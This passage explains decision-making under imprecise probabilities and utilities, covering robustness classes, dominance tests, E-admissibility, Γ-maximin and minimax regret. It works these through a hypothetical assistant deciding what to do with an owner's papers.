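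Ríos Insua illustrates bounds and orderings with a broker who must choose one of six investments whose payoffs depend on market activity. The broker puts the probability of very low activity between 0.2 and 0.5, thinks low or very low activity is at least as likely as medium or high, and gives ranges for the utility of each payoff. These constraints reduce the six investments to four. At the loosest extreme, a person knows only how they rank the outcomes, and one action is better than another only if it is better for every utility function that respects this ranking. This test is usually called *stochastic dominance*, and *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) treats it as the limiting case of a set of utilities.

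Parametric families describe each candidate with a few numbers. The desk example uses one, since w alone fixes the utility function. Such families are convenient, but they can't represent a value that the formula leaves out. No choice of w describes an owner who doesn't mind losing the papers but would hate for a guest to read them.

Other classes start from a best guess and include everything near it. "Near" has several definitions, which we can compare by how small a departure from the guess can change the decision. With w = 0.5 and q = 0.35, discarding everything scores 0.025 higher than boxing, but boxing scores higher once q exceeds 0.40.

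An ε-contamination class contains every mixture (1−ε)·p₀ + ε·r, where p₀ is the best guess and r is any distribution. It suits someone who trusts p₀ except for a chance ε that it is completely wrong. With ε = 0.1, q can be anywhere from 0.315 to 0.415, a range wide enough to leave the two actions unranked. They can be ranked only if ε is no more than about 0.077.

A density-ratio class limits how far a prior's density can depart from the best guess's at any point. If the best guess is uniform for q between 0.1 and 0.6, and a prior's density must stay between half and twice the best guess's, the limits Lavine used, then the mean of q ranges from 0.27 to 0.43 and the two actions are again unranked. Unlike ε-contamination, this class contains no prior that puts a lump of probability on a single value.

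A norm neighbourhood contains everything within a maximum distance of the best guess. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event, so a limit of 0.05 allows q to range from 0.30 to 0.40, just short of a reversal. For utilities, the supremum norm measures distance as the largest difference at any outcome. If utilities can be wrong by up to δ at each outcome, the gap in expected utility between two actions can change by up to 2δ, so the lead of 0.025 is safe only while δ is below 0.0125. *Optimal alternative robustness in Bayesian Decision Theory* (Ruggeri, Martín and Ríos Insua, 2003) extends earlier work on ε-contamination to these two norms. It provides tools for detecting when a small change in the prior or the utility reverses a preference, and for finding the direction of change that affects the decision most.

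### Updating the class

When evidence arrives, the agent applies Bayes' rule to each probability model separately. After learning that an event D has occurred, a model p gives any other event B the probability

p(B | D) = p(B and D) / p(D).

Ríos Insua derives this from comparisons of likelihood, excluding models with p(D) = 0. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove the corresponding result for pairs of probabilities and utilities. Updating the probabilities in each pair while keeping its utility function gives new pairs that represent the person's preferences given the event.

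Suppose the assistant sees a diary entry that is three times as likely if the owner will need the papers as if the owner won't. Each q becomes 3q/(1+2q), so the range from 0.1 to 0.6 becomes 0.25 to 0.82. Every model now gives a higher probability that the papers matter, but the range is slightly wider than before. Updating takes the evidence into account, but it doesn't necessarily bring the models closer together.

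The rule updates beliefs about facts but does not change utilities. To learn about values, the agent has to treat the owner's choices as evidence about which utility function is right. There are two ways to set this up, and they respond differently to human error.

### A class of utilities or a class of priors

One formulation uses a class of point utilities, where each candidate is a single utility function that is either in the class or out of it. If the agent treats a choice as free of error, it removes the candidates that conflict with that choice, as the owner's two past choices ruled out some values of w. Noisy choices don't remove any candidates, because under Boltzmann rationality every choice has some chance of occurring under every candidate. Narrowing the class then requires an additional rule, such as dropping candidates that make the observed choices very improbable.

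The other formulation is a class of priors over reward functions. Each prior assigns probabilities to the candidate reward functions, and the agent updates every prior on the same choices. Suppose w is either 0.3 or 0.7, and the priors in the class give 0.7 a probability of anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. The owner then refuses to lose half of a set of important papers for a gain of 0.5 in tidiness. Refusing leaves an owner with w = 0.3 better off by 0.2 and an owner with w = 0.7 worse off by 0.2. With β = 5, they refuse with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, respectively. After one refusal, the probability of w = 0.7 ranges from 0.08 to 0.60 across the class, and after a second, from 0.03 to 0.35. A class containing only the two utility functions would still include both, and would not show that w = 0.3 now fits the evidence much better.

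For a single decision with no further learning, a class of priors reduces to a class of point utilities. By the result on averaging, each prior is equivalent to its mean reward function, so the agent can compare actions under those means alone. If the class contains every prior over the candidates, including those that put all their probability on one candidate, it gives the same rankings as the candidates. Noisy choices also can't narrow this class, because a prior that puts all its probability on w = 0.7 stays the same whatever the owner does.

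A narrower class of priors lets the agent rank more pairs of actions. If q is 0.2, discarding everything beats boxing when w is above one third, so the agent cannot rank the two if its class contains point utilities with w from 0.3 to 0.7. If the agent can instead justify the claim that the mean of w lies between 0.4 and 0.6, discarding is better under every prior. However, the owner's w may actually be 0.3, in which case boxing is better, and this agent lets the other possibilities outweigh that one.

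### One unknown value, or several

The class can also be read in two ways. On the *sensitivity analysis* reading, the owner has one precise utility function and there is one right probability model, but nobody has measured them exactly. The class contains the remaining candidates, and a perfect measurement would leave only one. On the other reading, the owner's attitude is itself indeterminate, and the class describes it completely. For example, the owner may have no exact rate at which tidiness makes up for lost papers.

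Levi calls the first condition imprecision and the second indeterminacy, and uses a pair of bets to show how they differ in practice. One bet pays $55 if a hypothesis is true and loses $45 if it is false. The other pays $55 if it is false and loses $45 if it is true. If utility is proportional to money, the first bet is worth taking when the probability of the hypothesis is above 0.45, and the second when it is below 0.55. At least one bet is worth taking at every probability, so someone with a single probability, even one they cannot identify, makes a mistake if they turn down both when offered each on its own. Levi holds that someone whose probability is indeterminate may turn down both without being irrational, because neither refusal commits them to a particular number.

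The statistician Peter Walley also rejects the idea of a hidden true probability. He starts from the gambles that a person is willing to accept, and uses a set of probabilities to summarise that willingness. Walley and Levi disagree about which actions a person with such a set may choose. Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, show that how the class is interpreted can also affect what it contains. If one true utility function applies in every state, every candidate must apply in every state too. If the class only summarises what a person will accept, the limits on utility must be the same in each state, but a candidate may use different utility functions in different states.

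An assistant may need both readings at once. Whether the owner will need the papers is a matter of fact, and better records would narrow the range for q. The range for w could also reflect missing evidence, in which case calling the owner would narrow it. But the owner might never have thought about the trade-off, and might answer differently depending on how the assistant phrases the question. The assistant would then have a precise value for w that did not exist before it asked.

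## Which actions are acceptable across the class

A class of probability-utility pairs rarely picks out one best action, but it can rule some actions out. The three tests in common use set different conditions for ruling one out.

### Three tests

*Interval dominance* compares ranges. Under a given utility function u, the expected utility of an action varies with the probability model. Action b rules out action a if, for every u in U,

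min over p of E_p[u(b)] > max over p of E_p[u(a)].

Action b rules out action a if b is worth more under its least favourable model than a is under its most favourable one. Boxing the papers is worth 0.6w at every q and leaving them is worth 0, so boxing rules out leaving. None of the other three actions is ruled out. For an owner with w = 0.3, discarding everything is worth between −0.12 and 0.23, discarding half between 0.015 and 0.19, and boxing 0.18, so the ranges overlap.

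*Maximality* compares two actions under the same pair. Action b dominates action a if

E_p[u(b)] ≥ E_p[u(a)] for every p in P and u in U, with > for at least one pair,

and an action is maximal if no available action dominates it. Boxing dominates leaving. Discarding everything, discarding half and boxing are all maximal, because each of them beats each of the other two at some corner of the class.

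*E-admissibility*, which Isaac Levi introduced, requires an action to be best under at least one pair. Action a is E-admissible if some p in P and u in U satisfy

E_p[u(a)] ≥ E_p[u(b)] for every available action b.

Discarding everything is best at three corners and boxing is best at the fourth, so both are E-admissible. Discarding half is not E-admissible. It is at least as good as discarding everything only if (1−w)q is at least 0.5w, and at least as good as boxing only if (1−w)q is at most 0.3w, and no pair (w, q) meets both conditions.

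*Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes 2018, first published in 2007) uses six bets to distinguish the three tests. The bets are on a coin whose chance of landing heads is between 0.28 and 0.70.

| Bet | Heads | Tails | Expected payoff | Survives interval dominance | Maximal | E-admissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | yes | yes | yes |
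| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | no | no | no |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | yes | yes | no |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | yes | no | no |

Bet 4 is worth at most 2.30, less than the certain 2.35 from bet 5. The ranges of bets 1 and 6 overlap, but bet 1 is better by at least 0.02 whatever the chance of heads, so bet 6 is not maximal. Bet 5 is maximal but never best, because bet 2 beats it when the chance of heads is below 0.4, bet 3 when it is between 0.4 and two thirds, and bet 1 when it is above two thirds.

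The sets are generally nested. An action ruled out by interval dominance is worse than its rival under every pair, so interval dominance never rules out a maximal action. An E-admissible action is at least as good as each rival under some pair, so no rival is strictly better under every pair. Bradley (2015) points out in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* that ties are an exception. If a coin's chance of heads could be anywhere from 0 to 1, a bet on ten heads in a row is as good as a bet on one head at the two extremes and worse everywhere else, so it is E-admissible even though it is dominated. Bradley therefore also removes dominated actions from the E-admissible set.

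### Undominated but never best

Discarding half is maximal but not E-admissible because a maximal action needs only some pair that favours it over each rival, possibly a different pair each time, while an E-admissible action needs a single pair that favours it over all its rivals. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) also points out this difference.

Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, describe a politician who consults a committee of experts. An option is maximal if, for each alternative, at least one expert prefers the option to that alternative. It is E-admissible only if at least one expert considers it the best of all the options. With w = 0.3, an expert who believes that q = 0.6 would rather discard half the papers than all of them, and one who believes that q = 0.1 would rather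 discard half than box them, but neither would choose to discard half if given the full list of options.

Jansen and colleagues also propose a test between the two that limits how far apart the experts may be. For an owner with w = 0.3, discarding half can be justified only if one expert puts q at 0.214 or more and another puts it at 0.129 or less. Discarding half therefore passes if the test allows the experts' estimates of q to differ by about 0.09.

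*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2003) gives an example with the same structure. One bet pays 1 if an event happens, another pays 1 if it does not, and a third option pays 0.4 for certain. The probability of the event is somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75. Whatever it is, at least one bet is worth 0.5 or more, so the certain 0.4 is never best. But each bet can be worth as little as 0.25, so comparing the options two at a time does not rule out the certain 0.4.

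An assistant that may randomise can reject discarding half the papers by pairwise comparison alone. Suppose it flips a coin, discarding everything on heads and boxing the papers on tails. The average tidiness is 0.8 and the average share of papers lost is 0.5. Discarding half loses the same share but achieves a tidiness of only 0.75, so the coin flip is better by 0.05w under every pair. The coin need not be fair, because randomising dominates discarding half whenever the probability of discarding everything is between 0.36 and 0.55.

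Schervish and colleagues consider a single utility function and a closed, convex set of probability models. They prove that if an option is not best under any model, some mixture of options that are each best under at least one model is better than it under every model. Maximality and E-admissibility therefore agree whenever the agent may randomise. The result requires the set to be closed, and they give a counterexample in which part of its boundary is missing.

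The result can fail when utilities vary as well. Suppose the owner will need either some receipts, with probability p, or some letters, with probability 1 − p. The owner puts a weight of t on the receipts and 1 − t on the letters, and both p and t can be anything from 0 to 1. Let the values of the three options be:

- throw out the receipts: 1 − 3pt
- throw out the letters: 1 − 3(1−p)(1−t)
- keep both: 0

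For every p and t, throwing out either the receipts or the letters has an expected utility of at least 0.25, so keeping both is never best. But no randomised choice between the two dominates keeping both. If the assistant throws out the receipts with probability λ and the letters otherwise, the expected utility is 1 − 3λ when p and t are both 1, and 3λ − 2 when both are 0. The first is negative if λ is above one third and the second if λ is below two thirds, so at least one is negative for every λ.

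The theorem holds because averaging two probability models gives another model in the class. But averaging expected utilities that differ in both beliefs and values need not give the expected utility of any single pair of beliefs and values, as the case of Ana and Ben showed. An agent unsure about values therefore still has to choose between the two tests, even if it can randomise.

### Is pairwise comparison enough?

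Levi argues against maximality with the two bets that pay $55 or lose $45 on opposite sides of a hypothesis. The agent may take one bet or refuse both, and the probability of the hypothesis can be anything from 0 to 1. At every probability, at least one bet has an expected value of $5 or more, so refusing is never best. If each bet instead pays $45 or loses $55, both have an expected value of −$5 at a probability of 0.5, and refusing is best there. Maximality allows all three options in both cases, because no option is better than another at every probability. Levi objects that this ignores the difference in the stakes. Levi thinks an agent that is unsure which opinion to act on should still choose an option that is best according to at least one of them.

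The second set of bets also shows that E-admissibility depends on whether the class includes compromises. If the class contains only two advisers, one certain that the hypothesis is true and the other certain that it is false, neither considers refusing the best option. Adding advisers with probabilities in between makes refusing E-admissible but changes no pairwise comparison. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane prove in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty* that any two different sets of probabilities give different E-admissible options in some decision.

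Peter Walley, who defended maximality, noted that the disagreement disappears when the agent can choose any mixture of its options. Levi considers such cases the exception, and adds that if every mixture were always available, nobody could ever face a choice between just two options. A policy in a sequential problem can act at random, so the mixtures are usually available there, but the receipts and letters show that this is not always enough.

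Bradley defends maximality on grounds of consistency. A diner who finds steak acceptable when the only alternative is fish, and also when it is chicken, should find steak acceptable when all three are on the menu. E-admissibility violates this condition. Discarding half the papers is E-admissible against either discarding everything or boxing alone, but not when both alternatives are available. Levi accepts this because finding an option E-admissible does not commit the agent to a single opinion. Discarding half beats boxing only if the papers are unlikely enough to be needed, and beats discarding everything only if they are likely enough to be needed.

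Seidenfeld and colleagues require that an option that is unacceptable when mixtures are available remain unacceptable when they are not. Maximality violates this condition. For example, discarding half is maximal only when the assistant cannot randomise. Bradley finds the condition odd because it makes an option's acceptability depend on options the agent does not have. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock, 2020) gives axioms that characterise each test exactly, so the choice between the tests depends on which conditions one accepts.

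Ríos Insua sees no need in principle to go beyond the undominated actions, but notes that someone who knew the exact probabilities and utilities would choose an action that is best under them. The final choice should therefore be both undominated and potentially optimal, which is Ríos Insua's term for E-admissible. This is a good argument if the owner has one true w and there is one right q, since discarding half is then certainly not the best action for that owner. But the assistant does not know which action is better, and at each of the four corners, discarding half is closer in value to the best action than the worse of discarding everything and boxing is. E-admissibility does not take this closeness into account, so an assistant that mainly wants to avoid large mistakes has a reason to leave discarding half on its list.

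### Why the choice of zero and unit does not matter

Averaging over candidate utility functions requires a common scale, which preferences do not supply. The three tests do not need one. Suppose we replace each utility function u by

u′ = α_u·u + β_u,

where α_u is positive and both numbers may differ from one utility function to the next. Then

E_p[u′(a)] − E_p[u′(b)] = α_u·(E_p[u(a)] − E_p[u(b)]).

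The new zero cancels out and the new unit changes only the size of the difference, so the same action still scores higher. Maximality and E-admissibility depend only on which action scores higher under each pair, so the same actions remain acceptable under both criteria. This also holds for randomised actions, so the coin flip still dominates discarding half when each possible owner has a separate scale.

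Interval dominance has the same property as long as we compare the ranges separately for each utility function, as in the definition above. It would lose this property if we pooled the ranges across utility functions. For example, if we add 0.5 to every utility of the owner with w = 0.7, leaving the papers is worth 0.5 to that owner, while boxing is still worth only 0.18 to the owner with w = 0.3. The pooled ranges overlap, so interval dominance would not rule out leaving, although every possible owner prefers boxing.

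### Computing the sets

With finitely many states and outcomes, we can write the probabilities as a list p and the utilities as a list u. The expected utility of action a is then

E_p[u(a)] = p·(A_a u),

where A_a is a table with a row for each state and a column for each outcome. It has a 1 where the action produces that outcome in that state and a 0 everywhere else. The expression is bilinear, which means that it is linear in p when u is fixed and linear in u when p is fixed.

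In Ríos Insua's example of the broker with six investments, p has four entries, one for each level of market activity, and u has seven, one for each payoff. The best payoff has a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The second best is between 0.85 and 0.95, the second worst is between 0.30 and 0.60, and the other three have ranges in between. The first, second, fourth and sixth investments are undominated and potentially optimal, so the broker can drop the other two without making any estimate more precise. The broker still needs a further reason to choose among the four.

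To test whether action b dominates action a, we find the lowest value of p·((A_b − A_a)u) over the class. If linear constraints bound the sets of p and u, and every p can go with every u, the lowest value occurs at a corner of each set, which is also why four corners were enough for the desk. If the lowest value is positive, b dominates a. If it is zero, b dominates a unless the highest value is also zero.

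However, the number of corners doubles with each independent range, so a problem with ten ranges has 1,024. An alternative is to solve a linear programme for p at each corner of U. A linear programme finds the highest or lowest value of a linear expression under linear constraints, and standard software can solve very large ones.

Checking only the corners can miss E-admissible actions. When Levi's bets pay $45 or lose $55, refusing is best only at probabilities between 0.45 and 0.55, and a different bet is best at each end of the range. With one utility function, one linear programme per action shows whether some probability model makes that action best. When utilities vary too, the conditions are bilinear, and the pairs of probability model and utility function that meet them may not form a convex set. We can solve a linear programme at each point of a grid of utility functions, but this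 may miss an action that is best only between grid points. Proll, Salhi and Rios Insua (2001), in *Improving an optimization-based framework for sensitivity analysis in multi-criteria decision-making*, warn that such methods can take too long for meetings that need results almost at once, and look for ways to solve fewer problems.

Because the sets are nested, the agent can avoid some of this work. For n actions and one utility function, interval dominance requires 2n optimisations, while maximality requires up to n² − n. With 100 actions, that is 200 compared with up to 9,900. Troffaes therefore suggests applying interval dominance first, even if the agent will then use a stricter test. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* similarly recommends testing only the maximal actions for E-admissibility.

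### Acceptable does not mean good

An action that passes all three tests can still turn out badly. Discarding everything passes them, but if w = 0.3 and q = 0.6, it is worth −0.12. That is 0.30 less than boxing, and less than leaving the papers alone, which fails all three tests. "Acceptable across the class" means only that the class does not rule the action out, not that the action does well under every candidate.

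Usually no action is best under every pair, so *Bayesian Robustness with Quantile Loss Functions* (Arias, Hernández and colleagues, 2003) takes the undominated actions as a starting point. Bradley distinguishes between endorsing the options that pass a test and only rejecting those that fail it. For example, a vegetarian can reject every meat dish on a menu without thinking that the remaining dishes are equally good.

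The usual complaint about keeping every undominated action is that too many remain. In an example from Arias and colleagues, a person has to estimate an unknown quantity and has stated prior beliefs only as probabilities for ten intervals. The person's loss functions are so similar that, if the distribution were known exactly, the best estimate would always lie between its 45th and 48th percentiles. Even so, every estimate from −2.53 to 2.53 is undominated.

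Bradley illustrates the complaint with a coin whose chance of heads can be anything from 0 to 1. One bet pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. The other pays £1.01 if the next ten tosses all land heads and £0.01 otherwise. If the coin is fair, the first bet is worth 50 pence and the second about 1 penny. But if the coin never lands heads, the second is better by a penny, so it is undominated. It also passes the stricter test, E-admissibility.

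Levi replies that probabilities and utilities can't narrow the options beyond the E-admissible ones, and that the agent may choose among these by a second criterion, such as the highest worst-case expected utility. This criterion reflects something else the agent cares about, not a pessimistic belief about the facts. Walley also allowed a second criterion but applied it to all the maximal options. In the choice between refusing and the two bets that pay $55 or lose $45, refusing has the best worst case, so Walley's approach permits it. Levi's does not, because refusing is not E-admissible.

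Bradley accepts the complaint but still prefers maximality, as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a reasonable choice. The more selective rules Bradley examines all have their own flaws, and when the imprecision is moderate, removing dominated options is often enough to settle the choice. For example, if the assistant learned that w was above 0.6, discarding everything would be the only maximal action, even if q could still be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.6.

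## Picking one action: worst case, regret and the problem of units

The assistant at the desk still has three undominated actions and can carry out only one. Statisticians and economists have proposed several rules for choosing, each of which reduces an action's expected utilities across the class to a single score. The rules base that score on different quantities, and they don't all lead to the same choice in this example.

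### The best worst case

Γ-maximin takes its name from the Greek letter that statisticians use for a class of priors, and it goes back to the rule that Robbins proposed in 1951. It picks the action a with the highest value of

min over p in P and u in U of E_p[u(a)].

Boxing the papers is worth at least 0.18 under every pair. The lowest value is 0.015 for discarding half, 0 for leaving the papers and −0.12 for discarding everything, so boxing them is the Γ-maximin choice.

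Troffaes explains the rule as the best play in a game against "nature", an opponent who picks the probability model that is worst for the agent. The assistant has no such opponent, so a better reason to use the rule is the guarantee it gives. If the right pair is in the class, boxing has an expected utility of at least 0.18, and no other action guarantees as much.

Securing such a guarantee can mean giving up a lot of expected value. In Bradley's example, a coin could have any chance of heads. Γ-maximin picks a bet on ten heads in a row over a £1 bet on one head, because the ten-heads bet always pays at least a penny. If the chance of heads is 0.77, this choice gives up about 69 pence of expected value. Without the guaranteed penny, both bets have a worst case of 0, so the rule permits the ten-heads bet even though the other bet dominates it. Removing dominated actions first rules out the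 ten-heads bet in this second case, but doesn't prevent the loss in the first.

The main axiom that Γ-maximin violates is independence, von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition that mixing two gambles with the same third one does not change the preference between them. Bradley illustrates this with two bets on the same coin. Bet C pays £10 on heads and nothing on tails, and bet D pays £2 on heads and £8 on tails. The worst cases are £0 and £2, so the rule picks D. Now suppose the chosen bet counts only if a fair die lands odd. If the die lands even, the player gets nothing on heads and £6 on tails, whichever bet they chose. Choosing C is now worth £5 on heads and £3 on tails, while choosing D is worth £1 on heads and £7 on tails. The worst cases are £3 and £1, so the rule switches to C.

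The £6 on tails insures C, which is weak on tails. People who worry about an unknown probability may well want insurance, so this violation is easier to defend than most. According to *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013), the axioms Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave for the rule keep a weaker condition, certainty-independence. This condition requires the order to stay the same only when the third gamble gives the same result in every state and so cannot insure against anything.

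Γ-maximin can also pick an action that is not best under any pair. In Troffaes's example with six bets, it picks a certain 2.35, even though at every chance of heads at least one other bet is better. Levi avoids this by comparing worst cases only among the E-admissible actions. This restriction makes no difference for the desk, but it has a drawback. Bradley shows that adding a third option can change which of the first two Levi's rule picks. Between a bet that pays £10 on heads and a certain £3, the rule picks the £3. If we add a bet that loses £1 on heads and pays £8 on tails, the certain £3 is no longer best at any chance of heads, and the rule switches to the £10 bet.

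### Part average, part worst case

An agent that has a prior but does not fully trust it can score each action by

(1−ε)·average + ε·worst case,

where ε is between 0 and 1. This rule is Γ-maximin applied to an ε-contamination class around the agent's prior over the pairs. The most harmful contamination puts all its probability on the pair that is worst for the action, which gives the formula above. At ε = 0 the agent averages, and at ε = 1 it looks only at the worst case.

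With the even prior over w and q, discarding everything scores 0.325 − 0.445ε and boxing scores 0.300 − 0.12ε. The assistant boxes the papers if ε, the chance that its prior is worthless, is above 1/13 (about 0.077). Discarding half never has the highest score.

The mixture still violates independence, however small ε is. In Bradley's example, suppose the agent's best guess is that heads has a probability of one half. Bets C and D then have equal averages, £5 each without the die and £4 each with it, so their worst cases determine the ranking, which reverses as before. But the mixture has one advantage over pure Γ-maximin, which is that a dominated action always scores lower than the action that dominates it if the best guess gives some weight to every part of the class and ε is below 1.

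ε-contamination treats all departures from the best guess alike. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, describe a more flexible family called variational preferences, which scores an action by

min over p of {E_p[u(a)] + c(p)}.

The penalty c(p) is usually higher for models further from the best guess, so a far-fetched model affects the choice only if an action would be very bad under that model. Γ-maximin is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside the class and infinite outside it. Hahami and colleagues study a soft minimum over reward models, which also belongs to this family.

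### The smallest regret

An action's regret under a given pair is the amount by which it falls short of the best available action. Minimax regret picks the action with the lowest value of

max over p in P and u in U of {max over b of E_p[u(b)] − E_p[u(a)]}.

The desk gives these regrets:

| Action | w = 0.3, q = 0.1 | w = 0.3, q = 0.6 | w = 0.7, q = 0.1 | w = 0.7, q = 0.6 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
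| Discard all | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Discard half | 0.04 | 0.165 | 0.16 | 0.085 | 0.165 |
| Box the papers | 0.05 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Leave them | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

Minimax regret discards half the papers, although this is best under no pair, because it is never more than 0.165 behind the best action.

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, explain why planners often prefer regret to the plain worst case. Suppose that in one scenario every decision turns out badly and the choice makes almost no difference. A planner using a worst-case rule would consider only that scenario, and would give up large gains in others for a tiny improvement there. Their example is planning electricity generation in Britain, where homes may or may not switch to hydrogen heating. In some scenarios, the cost of building a hydrogen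 network would raise the total for every decision, and the worst-case choice would then depend on a cost that has nothing to do with power stations. This cost cancels out when regret is calculated, because it is the same for every decision within a scenario.

They also compared the two rules on random problems with three decisions and two equally likely scenarios, drawing every cost between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under the worst-case rule and 0.329 under minimax regret, compared with 0.5 for a random choice. The difference between the rules is small, but regret should help most when one scenario is bad for every decision, and these problems did not include such a scenario.

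With a single prior, minimising expected regret is the same as maximising expected utility, because the value of the best action does not depend on what the agent does. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, note that the two are no longer equivalent with several priors, because that value varies between priors. They measure regret against someone who also knows the facts, which in the desk example would include whether the owner will need the papers. This raises the largest regrets to 0.213 for discarding half, 0.252 for boxing and 0.348 for discarding everything, but does not change the choice.

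An assistant that may randomise can reduce its largest expected regret below the 0.165 from discarding half. If it discards everything with probability λ and otherwise boxes the papers, its expected regret is 0.30λ when w = 0.3 and q = 0.6, and 0.25(1−λ) when w = 0.7 and q = 0.1. The two are equal at λ = 5/11, where the largest expected regret is about 0.136. After the random draw, however, the assistant has either discarded everything, with a possible regret of 0.30, or boxed the papers, with a possible regret of 0.25, and both are worse than 0.165.

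An averaging agent could also make this randomised choice under one particular prior, which puts probability 5/11 on the pair (0.3, 0.6) and 6/11 on the pair (0.7, 0.1). Under that prior, discarding everything and boxing are both worth 0.311, while discarding half is worth 0.285. Statisticians call such a prior *least favourable*. Lim and Park stress that it depends on the decision problem and the available options, so it need not represent anything the agent believes.

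Only two of the four corners affect this calculation. Anderson and Zachary show that when a planner sets n continuous quantities, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the answer. They warn that a planner who uses a minimax rule to avoid arbitrary probabilities may instead rely on an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

### How the list of options affects regret

Minimax regret violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that adding an option should not change the choice unless the agent picks the new option. If the assistant considers discarding everything, the largest regret is 0.25 from boxing the papers and 0.165 from discarding half, so it rejects discarding everything and discards half. Without that option, the largest regret from boxing falls to 0.09 while that from discarding half stays the same, so the assistant boxes the papers.

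Discarding half has a larger maximum regret than either of the other undominated actions when only those two are compared. Its maximum regret is 0.165 to boxing's 0.09, and 0.16 to 0.135 for discarding everything. It has the smallest maximum regret only when all three actions are available, because boxing and discarding everything can each be much worse than the other. In other problems, two-way comparisons by regret can form a cycle, as Anderson and Zachary note.

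*Choice Structures in Games* (2023) points out that Γ-maximin never behaves like this, because an action's worst case does not depend on the alternatives. A single ranking of actions can therefore represent Γ-maximin but not minimax regret.

Anderson and Zachary worry that people could exploit this. When a planner chooses among projects from competing firms, a firm might submit an extra project that it doesn't expect to win, just to raise a rival's regret. Similarly, somebody who wanted the assistant to discard half the papers could remind it that it could discard everything. But according to *Maximin Safety* (2015), adding a dominated option never changes a choice made by minimax regret. Regret compares an option's value with the best available value under each pair, and a dominated option never raises that best value.

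The axioms in Stoye's (2011) *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* keep part of the condition: if there is no state in which a new option beats all the existing ones, adding it must not change the choice unless the agent picks it. Stoye treats the remaining failures of independence as a sign that the agent perceives ambiguity, meaning that it has no single probability distribution to rely on. This makes the behaviour understandable, but an assistant's choice still depends on which options its designers or its own search happened to include.

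### The smallest relative error

A small regret can be large in proportion to the loss that nobody could have avoided. Arias-Nicolás, Martín and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal actions in problems with convex loss functions*, therefore divide one by the other. If ρ(a) is the expected loss of action a under a given pair, and ρ* is the lowest expected loss of any available action under that pair, their rule minimises

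max over all pairs of (ρ(a) − ρ*)/ρ*.

In the paper's first example, a statistician has to estimate a number and the loss is the squared error. Three distributions are possible, with means of 0, 1 and 0.5 and variances of 10, 0.1 and 5. The worst-case rule gives an estimate of 0, because expected loss is highest under the distribution with variance 10, whose mean is 0. If the distribution with variance 0.1 is right, that estimate raises the expected loss from the minimum of 0.1 to 1.1, an increase of 1,000%. Under minimax regret, the estimate is 0.5, which can raise the expected loss by up to 250%. An estimate of 10/11 never raises it by more than 8.3%.

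The gap between the rules is sometimes narrower. In another of their examples, with two priors for the probability of success and one observed success, the largest relative increase is 19.5% for the worst-case rule, 5.6% for minimax regret and 5.1% for their own rule.

For the desk, we can measure losses from a perfect result, with the desk completely tidy and no papers gone. The largest relative increase in loss is 250% for discarding everything, 533% for discarding half and 833% for boxing, so the assistant discards everything. The 833% comes from the pair (0.7, 0.1), where boxing has a loss of 0.28 and discarding everything has a loss of only 0.03. We could instead measure gains from leaving the papers where they are, and compare the share of the best possible gain that each action gives up. The largest share is 37% for boxing, 92% for discarding half and 167% for discarding everything,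 so the assistant boxes the papers.

The rule thus depends on where we put the zero. It also fails if some action has zero expected loss under some pair, because we would have to divide by zero. Arias-Nicolás and colleagues exclude this case by assumption. Like minimax regret, the rule violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. For example, if we measure losses from a perfect result, discarding half scores better than boxing when the assistant can also discard everything, and worse when it cannot.

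### The problem of units

Unlike the tests of acceptability, every rule for picking one action depends on the zero point or the unit of the utility functions, which preferences don't determine. The table shows whether changing the zero or unit of one utility function in the class, while keeping the others fixed, can change the choice.

| Rule | New zero point | New unit |
|---|---|---|
| Average | no | yes |
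| Γ-maximin | yes | yes |
| Part average, part worst case | yes | yes |
| Minimax regret | no | yes |
| Smallest relative error | yes | no |

Suppose that the desk belongs either to a careful owner, with w = 0.3, or to a tidy owner, with w = 0.7, and that q still lies between 0.1 and 0.6. The worst cases and largest regrets are the same as before. Multiplying the careful owner's utilities by 5 does not change that owner's preferences, but the largest regrets are then 0.25 for boxing, 0.825 for discarding half and 1.5 for discarding everything, so the minimax-regret choice is to box the papers. If we multiply the tidy owner's utilities by 5 instead, the largest regrets are 1.25, 0.80 and 0.30, and the minimax-regret choice is to discard everything. Much smaller factors are enough to change the choice. It moves to boxing when the careful owner's factor exceeds 1.52, and to discarding everything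 when the tidy owner's exceeds 1.88.

Changing the zero point can also change the choice. If we add 1 to the careful owner's utilities, the lowest expected utility is 0.52 for discarding everything, 0.435 for discarding half, 0.42 for boxing and 0 for leaving the papers. Γ-maximin now selects discarding everything instead of boxing. Every value for the careful owner is now higher than every value for the tidy owner, so only the tidy owner's utilities affect the choice.

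Puppe and Schlag (2006) find a related weakness in John Milnor's axioms from the 1950s, which imply the worst-case rule only if the payoffs in different states overlap. When one state's payoffs are always lower than the rest, a rule that ignores that state also satisfies the axioms.

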